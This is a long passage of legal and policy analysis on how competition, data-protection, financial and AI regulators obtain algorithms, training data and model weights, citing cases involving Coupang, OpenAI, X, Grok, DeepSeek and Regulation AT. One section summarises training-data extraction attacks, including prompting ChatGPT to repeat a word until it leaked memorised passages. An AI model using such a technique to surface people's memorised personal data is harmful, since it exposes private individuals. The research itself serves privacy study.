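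Coupang, South Korea's largest online shop, sells its own goods alongside those of outside merchants. In June 2024 the KFTC found that Coupang had pushed at least 64,250 of its own products up the search rankings between 2019 and 2023, regardless of how they would otherwise have ranked. It also found that Coupang had organised more than 2,000 employees to write reviews of its own-brand goods. The KFTC later set the fine at about 162.8 billion won. Coupang replied that a shop is entitled to choose what it displays, and challenged the decision in court.

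The reviews show the limits of inspecting an algorithm. An expert could read every line of a ranking formula that rewards good reviews, find nothing wrong, and miss that the company's own staff had written the reviews. The investigators needed personnel records and messages as well as the formula.

### The FTC's questions to AI developers

In July 2023 the *Washington Post* published the 20-page civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. It consisted of written questions and requests for documents. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by securing data poorly or by harming people's reputations with false statements.

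The questions covered much of what an investigator might hope to learn from the model itself. The FTC asked OpenAI what data it had used to train each large language model, where the data came from and how the company had obtained it. It asked how OpenAI retrained its models, how it assessed their risks before release, and what it had done about their tendency to invent facts about real people. The FTC also asked about a fault in March 2023 that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

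The FTC asked OpenAI for descriptions and records, not a copy of the weights or the full training data. This was a sensible start, because weights can't show what a company knew. But OpenAI's answers remain confidential, so nobody outside the investigation can judge whether they were complete or whether FTC staff needed more.

The FTC has since used special report orders for broader studies of AI. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. The obvious evidence for this study was agreements, internal analyses and written answers. FTC staff published a report on the partnerships a year later. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to provide information about "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set individual prices. It asked what data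 their products used and how customers used the results.

The study most concerned with how models behave began in September 2025, when the FTC sent orders to seven companies that offer chatbots as companions, including Character.AI's developer, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The FTC asked how they tested for harm to children before and after release, how they designed the chatbots' characters and how they made money from users' engagement. A company could answer these questions without giving the FTC any access to its models. If the company's tests were poor, the FTC would learn little more than that, because section 6(b) gives it no express power to require better ones, whereas the CMA could require them.

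### The Commission's demands on X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023. Part of the case concerns X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees.

In January 2025 the Commission also asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and any recent changes to it, with a deadline in mid-February. It ordered X to preserve documents about future changes to its algorithms until the end of 2025. And it asked for access to some of X's commercial programming interfaces, so its staff could investigate directly how X moderates content and how accounts go viral.

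The combination was well designed because the documents could show what X's engineers intended, and the interfaces let the Commission check the documents against what happened on the network. The preservation order required X to keep a record of any later changes. The Commission announced no demand for a copy of the whole system.

X, then called Twitter, had already published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, but not the training data or the weights of the models that helped to rank posts. Outsiders could therefore see the system's components and how they fitted together, but couldn't reproduce the ranking that a particular user saw. In January 2026, X published code for a newer system in which a model based on xAI's chatbot, Grok, does most of the ranking. That month the Commission extended its investigation to cover the switch to the Grok-based system.

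The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. These breaches did not concern the recommender system, so the fine doesn't show whether the evidence about that system was enough to prove a violation.

### The French criminal investigation of X

French prosecutors asked for more. In January 2025 Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament, complained to the Paris prosecutor's office that biased algorithms had probably distorted X's ranking. The office opened an inquiry and in July assigned it to the gendarmerie, a national police force. The suspected offences were tampering with an automated data system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as an organised group.

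Later that month, X said publicly that the authorities had demanded its recommendation algorithm and real-time data about all users' posts. It refused the demand and said it had a legal right to do so. X denied the allegations and called the investigation politically motivated. It objected that the material would go to two researchers it considered hostile, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, although Panahi told Reuters he had no part in the investigation. It also complained that the "organised group" label allowed the police to tap its employees' devices.

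X's objection to the choice of experts is stronger than its claim that the investigation is political. Companies under suspicion often make that claim, and it alone is no reason to withhold evidence. But anyone who studies a ranking system closely could learn how to exploit it. Prosecutors could address that risk by choosing different experts or by letting them work only on X's premises.

The breadth of the request is harder to defend, if X described it accurately. To find out whether someone had altered the ranking, investigators would need earlier versions of the system, records of changes and samples of what users saw at the time. Live data on every post would expose millions of people unconnected to the case and reveal little about the earlier changes.

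On 3 February 2026, French investigators searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Prosecutors also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews in April. By then they had widened the investigation to include Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes produced by Grok. X denied wrongdoing and condemned the search as political. Grok's use of personal data also concerns data protection regulators.

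When the prosecutors announced the search, they did not say they had obtained the algorithm. Searching a local office is probably a poor way to get it, because a company based in the United States has little reason to keep its ranking system in Paris. Employees there may have passwords to systems elsewhere, but using them raises the question of whether a French search extends to computers abroad.

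### How often regulators took the code

As far as the public accounts show, none of these authorities took the code. Only the French prosecutors are known to have demanded the whole algorithm, and X refused. Records of results and experiments were enough for the Commission to win the Google Shopping case. The KFTC established how Naver's formula had changed, and the FTC relied on written answers and documents for its AI inquiries. For X's recommender system, the Commission added direct access through programming interfaces.

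This is decent evidence that a regulator can investigate a ranking system without holding a copy of it, but not proof, because authorities keep most of their evidence confidential and may have inspected code without announcing it. Several of the inquiries also ended without a finding on the algorithm or are still open, so they do not show whether explanations and records were enough.

Explanations can also be wrong. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission later found that automatic matching had been technically possible at the time and that Facebook staff had known it. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information. A demonstration on Facebook's own systems might have exposed the error before the Commission approved the purchase,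 and the Commission would not have needed to copy anything.

The older cases are also an imperfect guide to newer systems. The KFTC could point to a multiplier of 1.5 that Naver's engineers had chosen. If a large model does the ranking, the same preference may exist only as a pattern spread across its weights, with no line of code for an investigator to find. Experiments like those used in Google Shopping would still reveal the effect.

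## Powers of data protection regulators over models and training data

Data protection regulators have a more direct route to training data than competition regulators do, because their laws protect the personal details in it. Each EU country has an authority that enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main law on personal data. These authorities can inspect a training set containing people's names and posts. Their power to inspect model weights is less certain, because it depends partly on whether weights contain personal data, and regulators have disagreed about that.

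### What regulators can demand

Article 58(1) of the GDPR allows a data protection authority to audit a company and order it to provide any information the authority needs for its work. The authority can also obtain "access to all personal data and to all information necessary" for its tasks. It can enter premises and access data processing equipment, subject to procedural rules that in some countries require a judge's approval. These powers cover both the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and any "processor" that handles data on its behalf, such as a cloud company. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

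The list doesn't mention models, algorithms or copying. An authority that wants to examine weights could argue that they are personal data, or that it needs them to investigate how the developer trained the model. The second argument works even if the weights contain no personal data, as long as the authority can explain why documents and queries aren't enough. Either argument entitles the authority only to "access" to the weights, not to a copy.

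Britain kept this list when it left the EU, but its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), mostly has to use these powers by sending notices. An information notice requires a company to provide information. An assessment notice allows an inspection, in which the company may have to admit officials to its premises, provide copies of documents and let them watch it process personal data.

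The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* clarified that an information notice can require documents, and allowed an assessment notice to require the company to commission and pay for a report, according to the British government's *Data Use and Access Act factsheet*. The Act also introduced interview notices, which compel a person to answer questions. The power to demand documents took effect in August 2025 and the other two powers on 5 February 2026, according to Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

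Of the ICO's new powers, the power to require an expert report could matter most for AI. Unlike the CMA, the ICO has no express power to order a new test, but an expert writing a report on a model would presumably need to test it. Interviews can help establish what engineers knew. In *One year on* (2026), the ICO said it would use the new powers where necessary in the most serious cases, although its guidance on them was still in draft.

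### Whether weights contain personal data

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, in Germany, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models don't contain personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts how likely each fragment is to follow others. The model doesn't store the name itself as a record. EU courts have treated an internet address or a vehicle number as personal data because it points to a particular person or to something that person owns. In the Commissioner's view, the fragments and the mathematical relationships between them don't point to anyone.

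If a model's weights contain no personal data, storing the model isn't processing personal data, and people can't demand that their details be erased from the weights. They can still demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Denmark's data protection authority took a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

Models sometimes reproduce their training data. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised. Of these, 604 contained text copied from the training data, in some cases including individuals' names, phone numbers and email addresses.

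Hamburg replied that a match could be a coincidence, and that nobody can check without the training data. It added that the law should disregard such attacks because they take so much skill and money, and EU law considers only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. It also described the problem as one seen in fine-tuned models.

These replies are not very convincing. GPT-2 had no fine-tuning, and coincidence can't explain hundreds of long exact matches. The cost can also be low. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to produce passages from its training data. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 of queries. OpenAI could block that trick, but the memorised text was already in the model. A regulator can check the results by demanding access to the developer's training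 data.

Models memorise only a fraction of their training data. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position, arguing that a model contains only the few personal details it memorised because they appeared often. Retrieving these details requires the right prompt, so whether they count as personal data depends on whether someone is reasonably likely to use that prompt.

In December 2024, at Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and someone may be able to extract it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about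 people in the training set, and an insignificant chance that ordinary queries would produce such data, even by accident. Each model must be assessed separately, considering the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer's assertion that its model is anonymous isn't enough without evidence.

A frontier model will probably fail that test. It can usually give a well-known politician's date of birth without searching the web, because it learned the date in training. A small model trained on hospital records to predict a single number might pass. The opinion is guidance rather than a judgment, but the Board expects authorities to take "utmost account" of it when they investigate.

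Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) was still collecting views on how to handle personal data in models after the opinion, through its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* in the summer of 2025. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether that holder can reasonably identify the people concerned. The case was about comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, not AI. But its reasoning suggests that the same file of model weights could be personal data for the developer, which can compare it with the training set, and not for a business that only runs the model.

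Two copyright judgments from November 2025 reached opposite conclusions on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, because simple prompts reproduced them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stability AI's image model did not store copies of the photographs used to train it. Neither court was applying data protection law, but the Munich approach is closer to the EDPB's, since both consider what someone can get out of the model rather than how the model file represents the training data.

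In September 2024, California adopted a bill amending its privacy law to recognise that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator behind the bill, told Bloomberg Tax it was "fascinating" that anyone would argue that models store no private data (*Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*).

### What regulators asked for in Italy

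Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened its case against OpenAI after a fault in March 2023 exposed some ChatGPT users' details. It restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data on 30 March, then lifted the restriction in April on condition that OpenAI made changes.

The Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), describes two requests for information. In April 2023, the Garante asked how ChatGPT worked, what OpenAI told people about the use of their data, how it kept out children under 13, and what had happened in the breach. In October, the Garante asked for more detail, including whether OpenAI had ways of detecting names, places and dates in its training text. As the decision describes them, neither request was for the weights or a copy of the training data.

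OpenAI sent written answers and a set of documents. It said that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and that it couldn't exclude all personal information in advance. It also supplied separate assessments of the privacy risks and its legal grounds for using the data.

The GDPR requires a company to identify its legal grounds before it starts using personal data. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the first draft of the risk assessment dated from February 2023, and the assessment of legal grounds had no date. The Garante therefore concluded that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified any grounds in time.

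The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for this and other violations. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where that base is. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base in February 2024, and the court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland then, even though it concerned earlier conduct.

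The court did not rule on OpenAI's nine other objections. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the allegations to pass to the Irish regulator (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). The Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal when the judgment came out, and in June ADVANT Nctm described the Italian part of the case as closed "for now". *Establish, Then Escape*, an article on the European Law Blog, disputes the court's reasoning and warns of an enforcement gap for the period when ChatGPT was launched.

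Anyone making a demand needs to check which authority is competent before deciding what to ask for. An authority with good evidence can still lose jurisdiction over the case if the developer opens an office in Dublin during the investigation.

The DeepSeek case began in January 2025, when the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, where it came from, what they had used to train the model and whether they stored users' data in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Within days the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. In its report on the year, the Garante noted that people had downloaded the app millions of times in a few days (Garante 2026). The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR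 Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

DeepSeek had already published its model's weights, but the Garante still lacked the information it had requested, such as the sources of the training data and what happened to users' conversations. The Garante could penalize DeepSeek for not providing it by restricting the service, but this did not get the Garante the information and could not stop Italians from running the downloaded weights on their own computers.

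### The Irish and British inquiries into Grok

In August 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator asked the High Court to stop X from using European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month on that basis. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers against AI before.

X's promise didn't settle whether the earlier training had been lawful, and in April 2025 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into this. The regulator needs to know which posts X supplied, when, and on what legal grounds. Transfer records and a supervised search of the dataset should be enough to establish most of this. The weights might show that Grok had memorised certain posts, but if Grok couldn't reproduce a post, that wouldn't prove X had left it out of the training data.

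In February 2026 both regulators opened investigations into the sexualised images of real people that Grok had produced. The ICO is investigating X and xAI, including whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok. Investigators can test Grok's behaviour with queries, but the question also concerns what the companies decided before release. The ICO announced its investigation two days before its powers to compel interviews and order reports came into force.

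None of these authorities announced a demand for Grok's weights when it opened its case. Some may have requested them confidentially, but investigating the published allegations doesn't obviously require a copy.

### Deletion instead of disclosure

A regulator that finds a model unlawful may want the developer to destroy it. The FTC has obtained several orders requiring this in the United States. Everalbum, a photo storage company, used customers' photos to build face recognition models and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the models and the photos it had kept from closed accounts.

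WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled in 2022 over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from that data. In 2023 Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same.

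These orders apply to any model developed with the data, whether or not the model still contains it, so they avoid the European dispute about weights. However, all three were settlements, so no court tested how far the FTC could impose such a remedy on an unwilling company. None involved a frontier model, which would cost far more to replace.

European authorities can also order deletion. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists erasing the unlawfully used part of a dataset and, where that isn't possible, erasing the whole dataset or the model itself. The measure must be proportionate, and an authority can consider whether retraining would fix the problem. Hamburg's data protection authority holds that unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of using the model afterwards, which would make an order against the model much harder to justify.

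Deletion is safer than disclosure but difficult to verify. Everalbum had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement, which gives a company good reason to be honest but can't prove that no backup remains. Deletion also destroys evidence, so an investigator should first check that the model isn't needed as evidence in another case.

### When the regulator holds the data

An authority that copies a training set starts processing the personal data of everyone in it, perhaps hundreds of millions of people with no connection to the case. Under the GDPR, it would normally become a controller of that data. It would need a legal basis, could take only the data it needed, and would have to keep that data secure. If the data were stolen, a national authority might have to report the breach to itself, because it is the regulator that receives such reports.

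Sensitive data makes this harder. The EDPB cites a 2023 Court of Justice ruling on data that a company collects in bulk and can't separate at the time of collection. If the data includes even one sensitive item, such as a detail of someone's health, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data covers all of it unless an exception applies. Any large web scrape will include such details. An authority could probably rely on the exception for substantial public interest, but it would need a law that supports this and protects the people concerned.

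If the European Commission copied the data, it would answer to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The Supervisor's powers, listed in EDPS (2019), closely match those in Article 58 of the GDPR, so it could demand access to the Commission's copy and the equipment holding it. US court orders that require developers to disclose users' chat logs raise similar privacy problems.

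An authority can avoid having to store and guard a whole collection of training data by searching it on the developer's machines and taking away only the results, though it would still be processing personal data during the search. If the EDPB is right that model weights can contain personal data, an authority that demands a copy of a model on those grounds would have to protect that copy as personal data too.

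## Powers of financial regulators and the dispute over trading source code

Competition and data protection regulators usually demand information because they suspect wrongdoing or want to study a market. Financial regulators also have a standing authority, called supervision, to examine a firm's books and systems without suspecting wrongdoing, and an examination may be purely routine. Firms accept this when they register or obtain a licence. Between 2015 and 2020, American regulators, politicians and trading firms disputed whether this access should extend to source code. That dispute is probably the closest precedent for one over model weights.

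### What financial supervisors can examine

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises stockbrokers and investment advisers, among others. The Securities Exchange Act makes brokers' records subject to "reasonable periodic, special, or other examinations", which SEC examiners can carry out without a subpoena. The Act doesn't mention source code, but at least some lawyers assumed examiners could ask for it. *US House Bill Aims to Curtail SEC Staff's Ability*, a note by the law firm Proskauer on a 2017 bill, explained that the bill would stop SEC staff from obtaining trading code through examination requests.

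Under Article 17(2) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator. The regulator can then require a description of the firm's trading strategies, the limits set on the system, the main risk controls and details of how the firm tested it. It can also ask for further information "at any time". These powers give the regulator information about the system rather than a copy of the code. Article 69 goes further, giving the regulator access to any relevant document or data and the right to "receive or take a copy of it". That wording is probably broad enough to cover source code.

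In Britain, section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act allows the two main financial regulators to demand information and documents they reasonably need from the firms they authorise. Section 166 allows them to require a report by an outside expert at the firm's expense, much as the CMA can. The expert could study a trading system on the firm's own computers and give the regulator only the findings, so the regulator would not need to store the code. Companies that have supplied relevant services to the firm must also help the expert, and a court can order them to do so.

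### What Regulation AT proposed

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees American markets in futures and other derivatives. By 2014, more than 95% of trading on futures exchanges was electronic, and automated systems took part in over 60% of it. Two accidents had shown the risks of this automation. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, automated selling helped drive down the prices of American shares and index futures, which recovered within the hour. In 2012 Knight Capital, a securities trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of a coding error.

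In December 2015 the CFTC proposed *Regulation Automated Trading*, known as Regulation AT. Most of the proposal concerned risk controls, such as limits on the size and frequency of orders. But it also required each firm to maintain a "source code repository" containing all the code it used for live trading, with a record of who made each material change, when, and why.

The firm would have had to keep this repository under the same rule as its ordinary business records. According to National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading*, that rule made records "open to inspection by any representative of the Commission" or the Justice Department, and firms had to produce them promptly. So CFTC staff could have asked for a firm's code without a subpoena or a vote by the commissioners.

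Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo said he was "unaware of any other industry" that gave the federal government such easy access to intellectual property, according to DTN's *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015). He still joined the unanimous vote to publish the proposal for comment.

### The arguments for and against inspection

The CFTC's best argument was that it sometimes needs to understand an event before it suspects anyone. After a sudden price collapse, officials may not know whether a firm broke the law, made a mistake or reacted to someone else's mistake. The CFTC explained in its revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), that it typically used subpoenas to investigate possible violations, whereas its market oversight staff had a different job that included working out what caused a disruption.

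The agency also pointed out that Congress had already required registered firms to keep their records open to inspection. When people made trading decisions, officials could read their notes and question them. When a program makes the decisions, its code is part of the equivalent evidence. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that regulators without the code faced the "impossible task" of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone.

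The CFTC said it handled confidential information every day. Federal law prohibits its employees from disclosing trade secrets, and violators can be dismissed and imprisoned for up to a year. These penalties might deter an employee from leaking code, but they would do little to stop a foreign hacker.

Trading firms worried about theft because their code contains their strategies. A thief could copy a strategy or trade against it, and an agency holding code from many firms would be an attractive target. Some commenters feared that the CFTC planned to collect everyone's code in a central store. The CFTC replied that they had misread the proposal, under which firms would keep their own code and the agency would not routinely ask for it.

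The firms' other main objection concerned due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes property. Firms can challenge a subpoena's scope, timing and manner, or claim that some of the material is legally privileged, but the 2015 proposal gave them no comparable opportunity.

Some critics also doubted that the code would be much use. They said that the CFTC lacked the staff to understand it, and that code alone would not explain a strange trade. At a public CFTC meeting in June 2016, trading firms said that when they investigated such problems themselves, they started with log files, which could show whether bad market data, a changed setting or a person had triggered an order. They might then ask a developer to walk them through the code.

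The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, agreed with the CFTC that firms should preserve their code and track material changes to it. But it objected to the "repository" and wanted the CFTC to obtain a subpoena before seeing the code.

### The 2016 revision and the withdrawal

The CFTC's November 2016 revision covered only firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. The CFTC estimated that there were about 120 such firms. They would have to keep their code, their records of changes and their log files for five years. Code would no longer fall under the rule for ordinary records. To see it, the CFTC would need a subpoena or a "special call", a kind of order that its market oversight staff already used. The commissioners themselves would have to approve either one.

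The CFTC said its staff could then inspect the code at the firm's offices, receive it on secure storage media or on computers without a network connection, or transfer it to secure CFTC systems. Only inspection at the firm's offices would have left the code in the firm's possession.

Giancarlo voted against the revision, which passed two to one. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice* (2016), he pointed out that a special call would be no faster than a subpoena, because the commissioners would have to vote on either one. In his view, its only effect would be to deprive the firm of any say. He added that nothing in the rule would stop market oversight staff from passing the code to their colleagues in enforcement, who would then have it without a subpoena.

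He also noted that the secure inspection methods appeared in the CFTC's explanation but not in the binding text. He suggested that the rule itself could limit staff to reviewing code on the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and require them to return it afterwards. He warned that other authorities would copy the rule. The FTC might demand the code behind Google's and Facebook's services, and the United States could hardly object when China made similar demands of American companies.

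Giancarlo was right that the special call saved no time, and his complaint about the binding text is hard to answer. His argument about theft is weaker. He cited hacks of several government agencies, but a hacker can steal code just as easily whether the agency obtained it by subpoena or by special call. His suggestion that officials inspect code on the owner's premises was a better remedy for theft. The CFTC could have combined this with a chance for the firm to object first, which would have met both main objections and still let officials investigate a disruption without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

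Critics also argued that the rule would be unconstitutional. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles couldn't punish hotel owners for refusing to show police their guest registers without first letting them seek review from a neutral decision-maker. The Court allows more intrusive inspections in a few closely regulated industries, and futures trading might have counted as one. But Regulation AT never took effect, so no court decided the question.

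The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in July 2020 by three votes to two. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the majority specifically rejected requiring firms to produce source code without a subpoena. Brian Quintenz, who was in the majority, called the idea a "likely unconstitutional" overreach. Neither dissenter defended that requirement. Rostin Behnam complained that the majority was discarding the rest of the proposal because the industry disliked a few parts, and Dan Berkovitz conceded that some elements "may have been a bridge too far".

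The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), made exchanges responsible for preventing, detecting and mitigating disruptions. The CFTC kept its power to subpoena code but gained no new way to inspect it.

### The subpoena bills and the EDGAR breach

In January 2017, before the CFTC had finished collecting comments on its revision, Representative Sean Duffy, a Wisconsin Republican, proposed an amendment that would have barred the agency from compelling anyone to produce "algorithmic trading source code or similar intellectual property" without a subpoena. The House accepted the amendment by voice vote, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 35 to House Bill 238* (2017). The bill containing it later died in a Senate committee.

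In October 2017 Duffy introduced a similar bill for the SEC, the *Protection of Source Code Act*. The SEC hadn't proposed a rule like Regulation AT, but the bill's supporters worried that it might. Two weeks earlier the SEC had given them a new argument by disclosing that in 2016 hackers had broken into EDGAR, the system through which companies file their financial reports. The hackers had used a flaw in its handling of test filings (Congressional Record (2017)). The SEC later accused a Ukrainian hacker and a group of traders of making at least $4.1 million by trading on earnings results before companies published them.

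The breach helped the industry's case because it involved the same agency and the same kind of harm. Thieves had apparently profited from secret information held by the SEC that was valuable to traders. An industry letter of October 2017, FIA's *Support for "Protection of Source Code Act"* (2020), asked Congress to protect source code "from cyber-breach and misappropriation". The House Republican Policy Committee argued that collecting trading algorithms more freely would make the SEC a more attractive target, according to Bloomberg's *House Approves Bill That Makes It Harder for SEC to Obtain Trading*.

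But the breach was a better argument for requiring secure storage than for requiring subpoenas. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protection of Source Code Act* (2018) did not require the SEC to encrypt source code, leave it on the owner's computers or delete it after use. At most, it would have reduced the amount of code the SEC collected. Duffy had also proposed his amendment on the CFTC eight months before the SEC disclosed the breach, so the breach strengthened an existing campaign.

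The House passed the bill on 14 February 2018, by 271 votes to 145, as part of a package of financial measures. A committee had already narrowed the bill. An earlier text also protected intellectual property that "provides insight to" source code, which might have included a written explanation of how an algorithm works. The final text protected only the code and intellectual property that "forms the basis for design of" it. This left examiners freer to ask for explanations, although an original design document might still have been out of reach.

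The bill's supporters said that the SEC generally used subpoenas for source code anyway, so the bill would only put existing practice into law. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) said that the bill would "hamstring the agency from responding quickly to flash crashes". In the House debate (Congressional Record, *TRID Improvement Act of 2017*, 2018), the Democrat Maxine Waters warned that the bill would make it easier for high-frequency traders to manipulate markets undetected. Share prices had just fallen by about 10% in two weeks, and she blamed computer trading for the volatility.

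The effect would have depended on how often SEC examiners asked for code without a subpoena, which outsiders can't easily tell because examinations are confidential. A senator introduced a matching bill in December 2018, but it expired with that Congress three weeks later. None of these bills became law.

### What carries over to AI developers

Supervision depends on a firm being registered or licensed, and most AI developers are neither. The CFTC faced the same problem with trading firms that didn't handle customers' money. It needed to register them before it could supervise them, but it dropped its proposal to do so along with the rest of Regulation AT.

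A legislature could create a supervisor for AI. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervision is warranted for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because no other form of regulation could limit the dangers of AI while preserving its benefits. It proposes supervision only where the objective is important enough to justify giving officials broad discretion, and where supervisors could achieve it. The second condition may be harder to meet. If critics doubted that the CFTC could understand trading code, they would have more reason to doubt that a new agency could examine a frontier model, especially when developers can pay experts far more than governments can.

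The theft objection is stronger for model weights than it was for trading code. Stealing a trading algorithm mostly harms its owner, and the strategy may stop working when the market changes. Stolen weights can endanger the public, and they keep working. AI supervisors would therefore have even more reason to carry out inspections on the developer's own systems.

Parts of Regulation AT would still suit AI. A law could require developers to preserve old versions of their models, along with logs and records of changes, without giving officials immediate access to them. Even the hedge funds' association accepted a similar requirement for source code. The law could also require an agency's leaders to approve each inspection of weights. But it should put the security conditions in the binding text, which the CFTC failed to do.

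Many trading firms used software from outside suppliers and couldn't have given the CFTC its source code. The 2016 proposal would have let such a firm obtain a certificate from its supplier and check that it was accurate, but the firm would have remained responsible for producing the code. One supplier, Trading Technologies, told the CFTC that it didn't give customers access to its source code. Banks already face the same problem when they use a frontier model through the developer's service, because they don't have the weights.

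In a survey published in November 2024 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 75% of responding financial firms were using AI, and outside suppliers provided about a third of the applications. Nearly half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Since May 2024, the Bank has expected large banks to keep a list of their models, including those bought from others, and have independent staff check them. The FCA has started a voluntary programme to help firms test AI in live markets. Banks can do much of this checking without seeing a model's weights, by testing its answers on their own cases.

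Financial supervisors also have some powers over the developer. If a British regulator ordered an expert report on a bank's chatbot, the developer, as a supplier to the bank, might have to help the expert, though enforcing this against an American company could be difficult. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks' contracts for critical technology to let supervisors inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents on site. It also lets EU authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

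These powers exist to keep financial firms safe and running. A supervisor could easily justify asking what would happen to a bank if a developer's service failed or the developer changed a model without warning. It would have much more trouble explaining why it needed the model's weights.

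## The European Union's power to demand access to AI models

The EU's AI Act, unlike financial law, regulates AI models directly, and one of its implementing rules explicitly mentions weights. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees developers of general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent dozens of requests for information, but the Commission had not announced any order requiring a developer to give access to a model.

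### From questions to an access decision

The procedure normally begins with an information request under Article 91 of the Act. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, where both sides can establish what information exists. The request must specify the information sought and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

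If the reply to an information request doesn't establish whether the developer is complying with the Act, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risk", roughly the danger that a very capable model could do serious harm across the EU, without first showing that an information request failed. Most frontier models probably qualify for this second kind of evaluation, so for them an information request is a sensible first step but not a legal requirement.

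Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Its request for access must give reasons and set a deadline. The AI Office may also hold another dialogue with the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards. One of the Act's recitals adds the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority decides against it. A developer could use that time to propose a safer form of access.

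Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, estimates that the maximum fine for refusing, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Christoph also gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. But Article 101, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, sets a single maximum for all these offences and allows fines only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

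The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A large developer might fear losing the European market more than the fine, and in urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off that market before opening formal proceedings, if the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

### What the Commission can ask for

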